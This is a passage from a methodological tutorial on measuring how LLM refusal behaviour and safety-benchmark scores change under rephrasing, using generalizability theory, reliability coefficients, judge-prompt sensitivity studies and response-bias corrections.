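- **Each model under each wording:** whether the wording affects models differently. Model A drops from 80% to 40%, while model B stays at 60%.
- **Each item under each wording, within a model:** whether the wording affects particular items. Every item drops by the same amount for model A, but for model B one rises, one falls and one stays the same.
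- **Variation between runs in the same cell:** chance.

Model A seems to have become less cautious in general, which is compatible with invariance. Model B seems to violate invariance, but this table is far too small to establish that. Even the change from one refusal in five runs to four in five could easily be chance (p = 0.21 on Fisher's exact test). A real study would need dozens of items and probably more runs.

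Wang and colleagues distinguish systematic from random effects of prompts. A systematic effect consistently moves performance in one direction, as when a persona in the prompt raises scores. They suggest that such a prompt may have activated a second trait that the tester didn't mean to measure, which is a problem for validity. A random effect changes individual results but not the average, which reduces reliability. They say nobody yet knows which prompts have which effect. A crossed design with repeated runs helps to find out. Model B's changes cancel out on average, but they are random only if they don't recur in new runs.

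The design only works if a wording condition means the same thing for every item. "Formal style" does, but "paraphrase 3" usually doesn't, because the third paraphrase of one item has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a nested design, in which each item has its own set of perturbations. This design can estimate the total effect of rewording, but it can't separate the general effect of a wording from its effect on particular items. *Brittlebench* also doesn't separate out variation between runs in its main analysis, so it treats its estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound.

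### Why temperature zero is not enough

Testers often set the temperature to zero to remove randomness. The model then always picks the most probable next word, but a new wording can still change which word that is. *Same Question, Different Answers* used deterministic output throughout, and for some models up to 47% of the paraphrase sets still contained conflicting results.

Temperature zero can also distort the size of the effect. As a simplified example, suppose a model's probability of refusing is 52% under one wording and 48% under another. At temperature zero it would always refuse the first and never the second, so a 4-point difference would look like a 100-point one. If the probabilities were 95% and 55%, it would always refuse both, and the tester would miss a 40-point difference. Running each wording repeatedly at the temperature users will get avoids both problems.

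Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove chance either. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated runs of the same wording without sampling differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. With sampling, two different wordings disagreed more often than two runs of one wording. Using five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, lowered the benchmark's measure of reliable success by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

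Chance can account for a large part of the total variance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance to repeated sampling of the same model with the same prompt, depending on what the researchers scored. The study used creative tasks, and refusals may vary less from sample to sample.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates chance variation from ten runs of one wording, and the effect of wording from 30 variants at temperature zero. This takes fewer runs than a fully crossed design, but it assumes that chance variation is the same under every wording. If answers vary more from run to run under some wordings, the estimate will be off.

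### Items and scoring

An item that every model refuses under every wording gives very little information about differences between models or wordings. Messing analysed answers to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that judge models rated about 94% of them safe, with the variation concentrated in the other 6%. A pilot can identify items that some models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. Some extreme items are still worth keeping, because a single failure on a request that a model should always refuse may matter more than many changes on borderline items.

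Capability tests have a similar problem when the items are too hard. In the AUGMENT study, six of the nine models scored between 23.5% and 27.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. One of them, Falcon-7B-Instruct, improved by a relative 6% with synonyms, or about 1.5 points. The gain is probably weak evidence of how wording affects the model's knowledge, since the model showed hardly any. The items should also vary in whether "yes" or "no" is the safe answer, so that researchers don't mistake a habit of agreeing for a disposition.

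The scoring rule has to be the same under every wording. If a judge model scores the answers, it should see the original request each time, because the rewording could otherwise affect the judge as well as the model under test. *Same Question, Different Answers* kept the grading prompt the same for all paraphrases and accepted a label only if at least three of four judge models agreed. Judges still add error, which a reliability analysis can estimate.

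The study also needs a rule for missing and unreadable answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* treats variation between runs as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers. Recording it as zero would have made a model that always declined to answer look perfectly stable.

### Who the respondents are

Factor analysis and item response models use differences between respondents to study a trait, so they require many respondents. With people, researchers usually want at least a couple of hundred. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. That is a very small sample for this method, and there are far fewer than 29 frontier models.

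Models are also related to each other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied how similarity between models predicts shared failures, and compared its own similarity measure with an earlier one, PhyloLM. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as the variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. The two measures ranked pairs of models differently, so a tester's estimate of how related two models are depends on the measure used.

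Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication, or false replication. *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) gives a simple example from evolutionary biology. If a lineage evolves along one path and leaves eight descendants, an analyst who counts them as independent will conclude that this path is about eight times as likely as one that left a single descendant. A tester who counts eight fine-tuned versions of one Llama model as independent could make the same mistake.

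A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models in the same family, the effective number of independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For example, 60 models in six families of ten, with ρ = 0.5, give about as much information as 11 independent models. The formula applies to estimating an average, and a factor analysis may lose more or less information. Keeping only one or two models per family helps, as does resampling whole families when estimating uncertainty.

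Testers who have too few models can use three substitutes, though none is very good. **Checkpoints**, saved versions from a training run, differ mainly in how much training they have had. They are well suited to studying how training changes a disposition, but a factor that appears across them may reflect little more than training progress.

**Personas** are an easy way to produce a lot of variation, and *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used them for this. But the variation may not resemble differences between real respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 31 models descriptions of 30 real people and had each model answer a survey 20 times per person. On one item, a model's average answer (1.99) was close to the people's (2.07), but the model answered "2" in 552 of 560 runs. Another model's answers correlated strongly with one field in the description, whether the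 person considered the changes in question relevant (r = −0.94), but barely correlated with the people's actual answers (r = −0.10). A factor analysis of such data would mostly reflect how the model responds to the persona description.

Personas may also affect a model's self-reports more than its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that personas made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent across separate conversations, but didn't bring their behaviour into line with those answers.

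**Repeated runs** of one model under one prompt differ only by chance. They make the estimate for that model more precise, but 20 runs of each of ten models still give only ten respondents. Kocielnik and colleagues had about 54 observations per model, from different temperatures, random seeds, system prompts and questionnaire versions. They used standard errors that allow for this grouping, and resampled whole models when drawing conclusions about models in general.

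Wang and colleagues suggest treating a model's answers under different settings as repeated answers from one respondent if they vary little, and as answers from a population if they vary a lot. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much variation should count as a lot. The rule has a worse problem in a study of rephrasing, because a very unstable model would count as a population and its instability would look like ordinary differences between individuals. It seems safer to choose the respondents based on what the conclusion is about, so a study that draws conclusions about models would treat each model as one respondent.

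### Differences between models, or the stability of one

A pattern across models need not hold within any of them. Suppose three models refuse 20%, 50% and 80% of questions about weapons, and the same shares of questions about medicine. Across models the two rates are perfectly correlated, and a factor analysis would find a single trait of caution. Now suppose that polite wording lowers each model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on weapons questions and raises it by 10 points on medical ones. The single trait describes how the models differ, but using it to predict how rephrasing affects one model would wrongly suggest that both rates move in the same direction.

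Patterns within models can also differ from one model to another. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how closely each model's stated attitudes matched its behaviour in the same conversation. On a task about honesty, the average correlation within models was 0.67, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was −0.73, so the average would have misled someone deploying that model.

A tester with only one model can treat each scenario as a respondent and each wording as a test item. The study then shows whether the model's responses put the scenarios in the same order under every wording, for example with the most dangerous ones refused most often. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* has a similar structure, measuring 120 simulated learner texts across prompts, models and runs. The result depends on the choice of scenarios, since a set that runs from trivial to catastrophic is easy to put in order.

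The tester can also compare each scenario's change with the average change across all scenarios. This identifies scenarios with unusual changes, provided most shift by about the same amount. But one model's data can't show that "caution" is a trait on which models differ, or that the test measures it equally well in another model.

### A checklist

1. Write down the conclusion that the study should support, and whether it concerns one model, a fixed set of models, or models in general.
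2. List what every rephrasing must keep and what it may change.
3. Decide whether the wordings are a sample from many possible ones or the exact ones that will be in use. Messing treats them as a sample, which allows conclusions about wordings outside the study. A company whose product has one fixed system prompt may not need that.
4. Prepare six to ten wordings, the number that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends, and have two experts confirm that they are equivalent before collecting data.
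5. Apply each wording to every item in the same way.
6. Fix the scoring rule, including what to do with unreadable answers.
7. Run a small crossed pilot. Thirty models, 60 items, eight wordings and five runs come to 72,000 answers, while five models, 15 items, eight wordings and three runs come to 1,800. Messing recommends using the pilot to find out where most of the variation comes from, and spending the rest of the budget there.
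8. Record model versions and dates, and keep the raw answers. By the time the researchers behind the generative-process study ran PhyloLM, eight of their 38 models were no longer available.

Some signs of a bad design are visible in the finished data:

- The wordings agree almost perfectly, and they differ by only a few characters.
- A handful of items account for most of the changed answers. The tester should reread those paraphrases before blaming the model.
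- The stated sample size is the number of runs or personas, but the conclusion is about models.
- Different wordings went to different items or different models, so nobody can tell which of them caused the change.
- One wording produced many more unreadable answers than the others, and the tester dropped them.
- Nearly every item gets the same answer from every model.

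## Reliability coefficients: how much of a score is due to wording

Reliability coefficients all estimate how much of the variance in scores reflects real differences. They differ in what they count as error, and the most common ones usually don't count the effect of wording. The same refusal data can therefore give 0.87 on one coefficient and 0.63 on another.

### Alpha, omega and the intraclass correlation

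Cronbach's alpha estimates how closely the scores on a test would agree with scores on another set of similar items. For a test of *M* items,

$$\alpha = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where σ²ⱼ is the variance of item *j* across models and σ²_X is the variance of the total score. If models that refuse one item also tend to refuse the others, the total varies far more than the separate items would lead anyone to expect, and alpha is high. For items scored 0 or 1, the same formula goes by the name KR-20.

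Alpha also rises as a test gets longer. If a test has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test *K* times as long:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a 50-item benchmark whose reliability would rise from 0.80 to 0.89 with 100 items and to 0.94 with 200.

Alpha tends to be too low if some items reflect the trait more strongly than others. McDonald's omega allows for this by giving each item a loading λⱼ, which is how strongly its score depends on the trait. With the variance of the trait set to 1,

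$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum_j \psi_j}$$

where ψⱼ is the variance of item *j* that the trait doesn't explain. Suppose four items each have a variance of 1 and loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Omega is then 0.72 and alpha only 0.66. Stanford AIMS Lab prefers omega for AI benchmarks, where a few items often separate the best models and most of the rest don't.

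Neither coefficient treats wording as a source of error if all the answers come from one wording. If a model is unusually cautious under that wording, it will refuse more of every kind of item, and both coefficients will count the extra refusals as part of its real level of caution. Alpha can also be high because the model tends to give the same kind of answer whatever the item says.

To account for wording, a tester can calculate each model's refusal rate under several wordings, then compute the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in those rates that comes from differences between models. Its consistency form ignores any shift that affects all models equally, while its absolute-agreement form counts the shift as error. If polite wording lowers every model's refusal rate by ten points, only the absolute-agreement form will fall. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* notes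 that the intraclass correlation handles one facet at a time. A facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different. The intraclass correlation therefore can't separate the effect of wording from that of the items or the judge.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, handles several facets at once. The tester first decides what the scores should tell apart (here, models) and which conditions could have been different (here, items and wordings). In a crossed design, each score is then a sum of separate effects:

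$$X_{miw} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_w + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mw} + \nu_{iw} + \nu_{miw,e}$$

where μ is the overall average and each ν is a deviation from it. The variance of each ν is a variance component. The components below are invented, for a test that scores a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0.

| Component | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.040 | Real differences in how readily models refuse |
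| Model × item | 0.030 | Models that refuse particular items more or less than their general level predicts |
| Model × wording | 0.010 | Wordings that affect some models more than others |
| Residual | 0.120 | Chance, and effects specific to one model, item and wording |
| Wording | 0.004 | Wordings that shift all models together |
| Item | 0.020 | Items that all models refuse more or less often |
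| Item × wording | 0.010 | Wordings that change the answers to particular items, for all models |

Taking square roots, we get a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models, and a change of wording typically moves one model's score by about 10 points relative to the others.

The generalizability coefficient is for ranking models, so its error term includes only effects that can change their order:

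$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{miw,e}^2}{n_i n_w}$$

where nᵢ and n_w are the numbers of items and wordings that the final score averages over. The dependability coefficient is for absolute levels, such as whether a model refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests. Its error term also includes effects that move all models together:

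$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w}$$

With 20 items and one wording, the ranking error is 0.030/20 + 0.010 + 0.120/20 = 0.0175, and the ranking coefficient is 0.040/0.0575, or 0.70. The table compares this design with two larger ones.

| Items | Wordings | Answers per model | Alpha within one wording | Ranking coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
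|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Adding items shrinks every part of the ranking error except the model-by-wording component, which stays at 0.010, so with one wording the ranking coefficient can never exceed 0.040/0.050 = 0.80. Adding four wordings raises the coefficient more than adding 180 items does, and requires half as many answers in total.

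Alpha computed under one wording would hide the effect of wording, because its numerator includes the model-by-wording component. Its expected value is 0.050/0.0575 = 0.87, whereas the ranking coefficient is 0.70. As the tester added items, alpha would approach 1, but the ranking coefficient would stay below 0.80. The intraclass correlation of the 20-item refusal rates across wordings would be much closer to the ranking coefficient, at 0.72 in the consistency form. It is slightly higher because it treats the 20 items as fixed.

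To estimate the components, a tester can fit a linear mixed model with a random effect for each one. In the R package lme4, the formula for this design is:

`score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|item) + (1|wording) + (1|model:item) + (1|model:wording) + (1|item:wording)`

The remaining variance is the residual. If each combination is run only once, the residual includes both chance and real effects of one wording on one model's answer to one item, and only repeated runs can separate the two. Researchers call the estimation of these variances a G-study. A D-study uses the estimates to choose the numbers of items and wordings for a later test, as in the table.

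Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same kind of ceiling in real data, with judge models in place of wordings. The study covered 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations), and judges scored their answers to chat questions from 0 to 5. On the MT-Bench questions, the ranking coefficient for a single judge from a panel of nine could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the judge scored. When Anand kept only the six current-generation judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80. The coefficient therefore depends on which judges the tester accepts, just as a coefficient for wording depends on which rephrasings the tester accepts.

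The ceiling also depended on the scoring method. On matched material, using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised it from 0.62 to 0.80. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.99 in a smaller experiment, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. These scores are for general quality, so they don't show how high the ceiling would be for refusals.

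### Agreement between runs

Researchers often check a judge model by running it several times with the same prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses a simulation to show how little this can reveal. Three judge models score 120 texts using four versions of the same rubric, with five runs each. Agreement between runs ranges from .91 to .94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is different from Cronbach's alpha. But once prompts and judge models count as sources of error, a single rating has a coefficient of only .74 for ranking texts and .67 for absolute scores. The simulation's variances were chosen rather than measured, so these numbers illustrate what can happen and are not estimates for real judges.

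Repeating the same prompt is also an inefficient way to raise reliability in this simulation. Five runs of one prompt on one judge raise the ranking coefficient from .74 to .78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two judges raise it to .88.

Repeated runs may not even measure chance variation, because the service that passes requests to the models can return stored replies. This happened at first in Anand's study, where 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies of earlier ones. If this had not been corrected, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

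Testing only a few wordings gives a very imprecise estimate of how much wording affects scores. In the tutorial's simulation, the estimated variance due to prompts was 0.053, but with only four prompts the 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. So a tester who finds a small effect across four wordings has learned little about how much other wordings would matter.

The judges in the simulation also reward longer texts more than human raters do, a flaw the coefficients can't detect. Because this bias is present under every prompt, the extra differences it creates between texts count as signal. A refusal test would have the same problem if every wording kept one alarming keyword that triggered refusals.

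The coefficient also depends on whether the tester wants to generalise beyond the conditions tested. If the three judges in the simulation are the only ones who will ever be used, their disagreements about particular texts no longer count as error, and the ranking coefficient for four prompts and three judges rises from 0.93 to 0.98. In the invented refusal example, a company whose product always uses one fixed wording can count the model-by-wording component as signal, so the right coefficient for 20 items is 0.87, the same as alpha. The company can't use that coefficient to predict what happens if a customer phrases the request differently.

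*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for test questions. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on a broader population of similar questions. The report uses generalized linear mixed models, which extend the kind of model above to outcomes such as right or wrong answers.

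### How much the judge's prompt changes a safety score

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much wording matters in safety benchmarks. Both tested whether a safety score changes when the judge's instructions are reworded and the tested models' answers stay the same. They therefore don't show whether a model's behaviour survives rephrasing of the request.

Messing had three judge models rate 141 answers to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, using five versions of the judge's prompt, three temperatures and eight runs. In the April 2026 version of the analysis, disagreement between judges accounts for about 44% of the total variance, and prompt wording for less than 5%. Messing concludes that adding judges or items is more worthwhile than working on the prompt.

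In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested 12 versions of the prompt for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge rated six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, a gap of 24.2 percentage points. Some versions differed in structure or in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, but even versions that matched on both produced rates up to 20.1 points apart.

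Much of the contrast between Messing's and Zhang's figures comes from their use of different statistics. Messing's figure is a share of the variance in individual verdicts, which depend heavily on the answer being judged. Zhang's is the gap between the highest and lowest averages over hundreds of answers. DeepSeek V3's 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, or a variance of 0.0077. Individual yes-or-no verdicts that average 26% have a variance of 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. So the wording of the judge's prompt explains only about 4% of the variance in DeepSeek's individual verdicts, even though it can nearly triple the reported rate. The same calculation gives 0.1% to 3% for the other five models.

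Differences between items mostly average out over hundreds of items, but a stricter judge prompt shifts the whole average. The judge prompt's wording can therefore be a large problem for the benchmark's score even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance in verdicts.

The designs differ too:

- **Number of judges.** Messing's component for prompt wording includes only shifts common to all three judges. If a wording makes just one judge stricter, the effect goes into a separate prompt-by-judge component. Zhang used one judge, so every effect on that judge counts. Messing also simulated a developer who tries several set-ups and reports the best score. In the version based on the safety data, the prompt-by-judge component was the largest source of variance that the developer could exploit, at 46%.
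- **Choice of wordings.** A language model wrote Messing's prompt variants, which may be more alike than variants by different researchers would be. Messing treats the estimate for wording as a lower bound.
- **Content.** A quarter of the HarmBench requests concerned copyright, where the harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points. It moved by at most 5.4 points in any other category, and by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The 24-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how stable a score for weapons requests would be.
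- **Models tested.** Scores for GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points across the 12 prompts, and the average over all six models was 13.4 points.

Messing's exact shares also depend on the scale. Nearly all the verdicts were the same, and a logistic scale suits yes-or-no outcomes of that kind. On that scale, the share for judge disagreement rises from 44% to 87%.

Zhang's published rates let us apply the coefficients to real safety scores. With the 400 requests held fixed, the intraclass correlation for a single judge prompt is about 0.85 in the consistency form and 0.72 in the absolute-agreement form. One prompt is therefore fairly reliable for ranking these six models and clearly less reliable for estimating how often each gives harmful answers. But when Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in the ranking under at least two prompts in 84% of the samples. Zhang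 had no human labels, so we can't tell from this study which prompt gives the most accurate rates.

Judges can be much less stable outside safety. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* covers tasks such as rating dialogue and checking answers to questions. With randomness almost switched off, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for repeated runs of the same prompt, but averaged only 0.34 to 0.47 across paraphrases, depending on the judge model. Human annotators given the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80. However, at a temperature of 0.7, repeated runs of the same prompt reached only 0.39, so ordinary randomness can cause as much disagreement as rewording.

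Messing calls the whole approach total evaluation error. It combines the variance components into a standard error for the benchmark's average score, and this standard error can be compared across designs. The usual standard error reflects only the variation between items. On the safety data it was 43% too small, and 95% confidence intervals based on it contained the target value only 80% of the time. Adding items makes this worse, because the interval narrows while the error from the prompt and judge stays the same.

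Using three prompts and three judges, with one run each, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one prompt and one judge, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the single-prompt, single-judge cost. For a pilot, Messing suggests at least 30 items, three prompts and five runs, or about 450 calls.

### When a coefficient describes the test set

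A reliability coefficient can depend mostly on the material being scored rather than on the judge or the wording. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions from known parts, so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and its output was readable for 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and would have been 0.523 for a judge that made no errors.

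KR-20 reflects how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. With only one judge and one prompt, the judge's effect on the scores can't be separated from everything else. Errors can raise the coefficient if they cluster. This judge's mistakes clustered in certain questions and answers, which made the verdicts look more consistent. If the mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Similarly, a refusal test that uses one wording can't separate the effect of that wording from everything else.

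Zhu also simulated judges with the same 4.7% error rate on sets of answers that differed more or less in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 because of range restriction. When the things measured are nearly alike, there is little real variance, so even a small amount of error accounts for most of the variation in scores.

Varying the prompt doesn't solve this problem. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how stable judges are under different prompts. But as Zhu points out, they treat any model with a reliability below 0.7 as basically unfit to judge. A good judge could fall below 0.7 simply because the answers it scored were similar in quality.

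A version of the absolute coefficient for tests with a pass mark is also easy to misread as the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, because it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of five points out of ten, Zhu's judge made the correct decision 93% of the time, but the coefficient was 0.60. For error-free verdicts, the coefficient was 0.54.

Range restriction is a particular problem in safety testing because developers train models to behave alike. Suppose the variance between models in the invented refusal example were 0.010 instead of 0.040, with everything else unchanged. With 20 items and five wordings, the ranking coefficient would fall from 0.89 to 0.68, although rewording would affect the models exactly as before. In practice some of the error would shrink too, since refusal rates close to 100% have less room to vary.

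Real data show the same pattern. Without DeepSeek V3, by far the least safe model on average, the intraclass correlations from Zhang's rates drop from 0.85 to 0.78 and from 0.72 to 0.65. When Anand compared only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of the four question sets. The reliability of 0.251 in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which came from only five models, could also be low partly because those models were similar. Conversely, a tester can raise a coefficient by adding one model with no safety training, without making the test more stable.

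It therefore helps to report the error in the units of the score as well. Anand recommends the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two models that is unlikely to be due to measurement error:

$$\text{MDD}_{95} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

The formula doesn't include the variance between models, so adding a very unsafe model to the comparison doesn't automatically improve the result. The result is also easier to estimate. In Anand's data, the interval around this difference was about ±7%, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems was over 100%, because that variance was estimated from only a few dozen systems.

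In the invented refusal example, the minimum detectable difference is 37 percentage points with 20 items and one wording. Increasing the number of items to 200 lowers it to 29 points, while keeping 20 items and using five wordings lowers it to 19. So even the design with a ranking coefficient of 0.89 couldn't reliably distinguish a model that refuses 80% of dangerous requests from one that refuses 90%.

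## Telling consistent content from fixed answering habits

A model that agrees with every statement, picks option A every time or refuses every request looks perfectly stable under rephrasing. Its flip rate is zero, its scores have no spread, and its repeated runs always match. Fleiss' kappa can't reveal the problem either, because it is undefined (zero divided by zero) when every answer is the same. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and five of the models answered every item with the same number.

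A fixed answering habit, which psychologists call a response bias, is a tendency to give a certain kind of answer whatever the item says. Rephrasing can't expose it, because a paraphrase is meant to keep the right answer the same, and a model answering from habit will also give the same answer. The tester needs items on which the habit and the disposition being tested lead to different answers.

### Items that expose a habit

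- **Reverse-keyed items.** Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A model that agrees with both has told the tester very little about neuroticism. A test of flattery can do the same by making the user right in half the scenarios and wrong in the other half.
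- **Swapped options.** In a test of risk-taking, the risky choice should be option A in half the problems and option B in the rest. A model that favours risk will then switch letters, and a model that favours A will not.
- **Matched requests that ought to get opposite answers.** Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" They found that stock refusal phrases in training data make models rely on superficial cues. A model that reacts to the word "shoot" may refuse every paraphrase that keeps the word, and only the harmless question would reveal the problem.

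### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of model *i* to item *j* as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, θ is the trait, b is the bias and ε is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the model's forward and reverse means are roughly

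$$\bar{x}_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{x}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{x}_f - \bar{x}_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{x}_f + \bar{x}_r) - m$$

In an invented example, a model answering on a scale from 1 to 5 averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.8 on reverse items. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0. A tester who used only the forward items would get 4.2 and conclude that the model is high on the trait, while one who used only the reverse items would flip the answers, get 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, and conclude that it is low.

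Suppose that a more formal wording lowers both means by half a point, to 3.7 and 3.3. The trait estimate stays at 3.2, while the bias falls from +1.0 to +0.5. With forward items alone, the change would have looked like a half-point drop in the trait.

The method assumes that the forward and reverse statements are equally easy to agree with. If the reverse statements are milder, respondents will agree with them more often, and the formula will count some of that extra agreement as bias. Meyer and colleagues left these differences out of their equation, but they could compare the models with people who had answered the same items.

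### How much of the difference between models is bias

They tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones: three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models, two Qwen models, one Gemini model and Grok 4.2. They used 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait). Five came from the personality questionnaire and 24 from a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk, such as choosing between lotteries. The human data came from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk. Each model answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero.

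Differences in bias move the forward and reverse means in the same direction, while differences in the trait move them in opposite directions. If ρ is the correlation between the two means across respondents, the share of the variance due to bias is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

On the five personality traits, ρ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Without the five models that always gave the same number, ρ ranged from +0.55 to +0.74, which would put bias's share at about 78–87%.

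These figures are a poor guide to frontier models, since half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive. Among the open models, bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly on any trait.

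The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to please the user doesn't explain it.

### How bias produces a high alpha

Before computing alpha, testers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a high score always means more of the trait. This also flips the bias on those items. Bias therefore makes two forward items correlate positively, but makes a forward and a reverse item correlate negatively. It follows from the equation above that, in a long test with a share *p* of reverse-keyed items, the average covariance between two items is about

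$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

The bias counts in full as if it were part of the trait when no items are reverse-keyed, and cancels out when half are. For example, if the trait accounts for 10% of each item's variance, bias for 50% and noise for 40%, the average correlation between items is 0.60 with no reverse-keyed items, about 0.23 with a quarter and 0.10 with half.

The real instruments followed this pattern closely. The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation among its items, and this relationship was stronger for the models (a correlation of −0.95) than for people (−0.41). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would accept as good evidence that the items measure a single trait. On balanced instruments the items were barely correlated, and alpha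 was sometimes negative, as low as −0.52 on one task.

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten ways they tried of presenting the items, including reversing the order of the options. Reversing the options on every item doesn't separate bias from trait, because the bias still affects all the items alike. They suggest reversing the options on only half the items, which would take less work than writing new statements, but nobody has tested this yet.

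### The same split for refusals

Signal detection theory provides a similar separation for refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, c, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 98% of both kinds has a d′ of zero, although its refusal rate on dangerous requests looks excellent.

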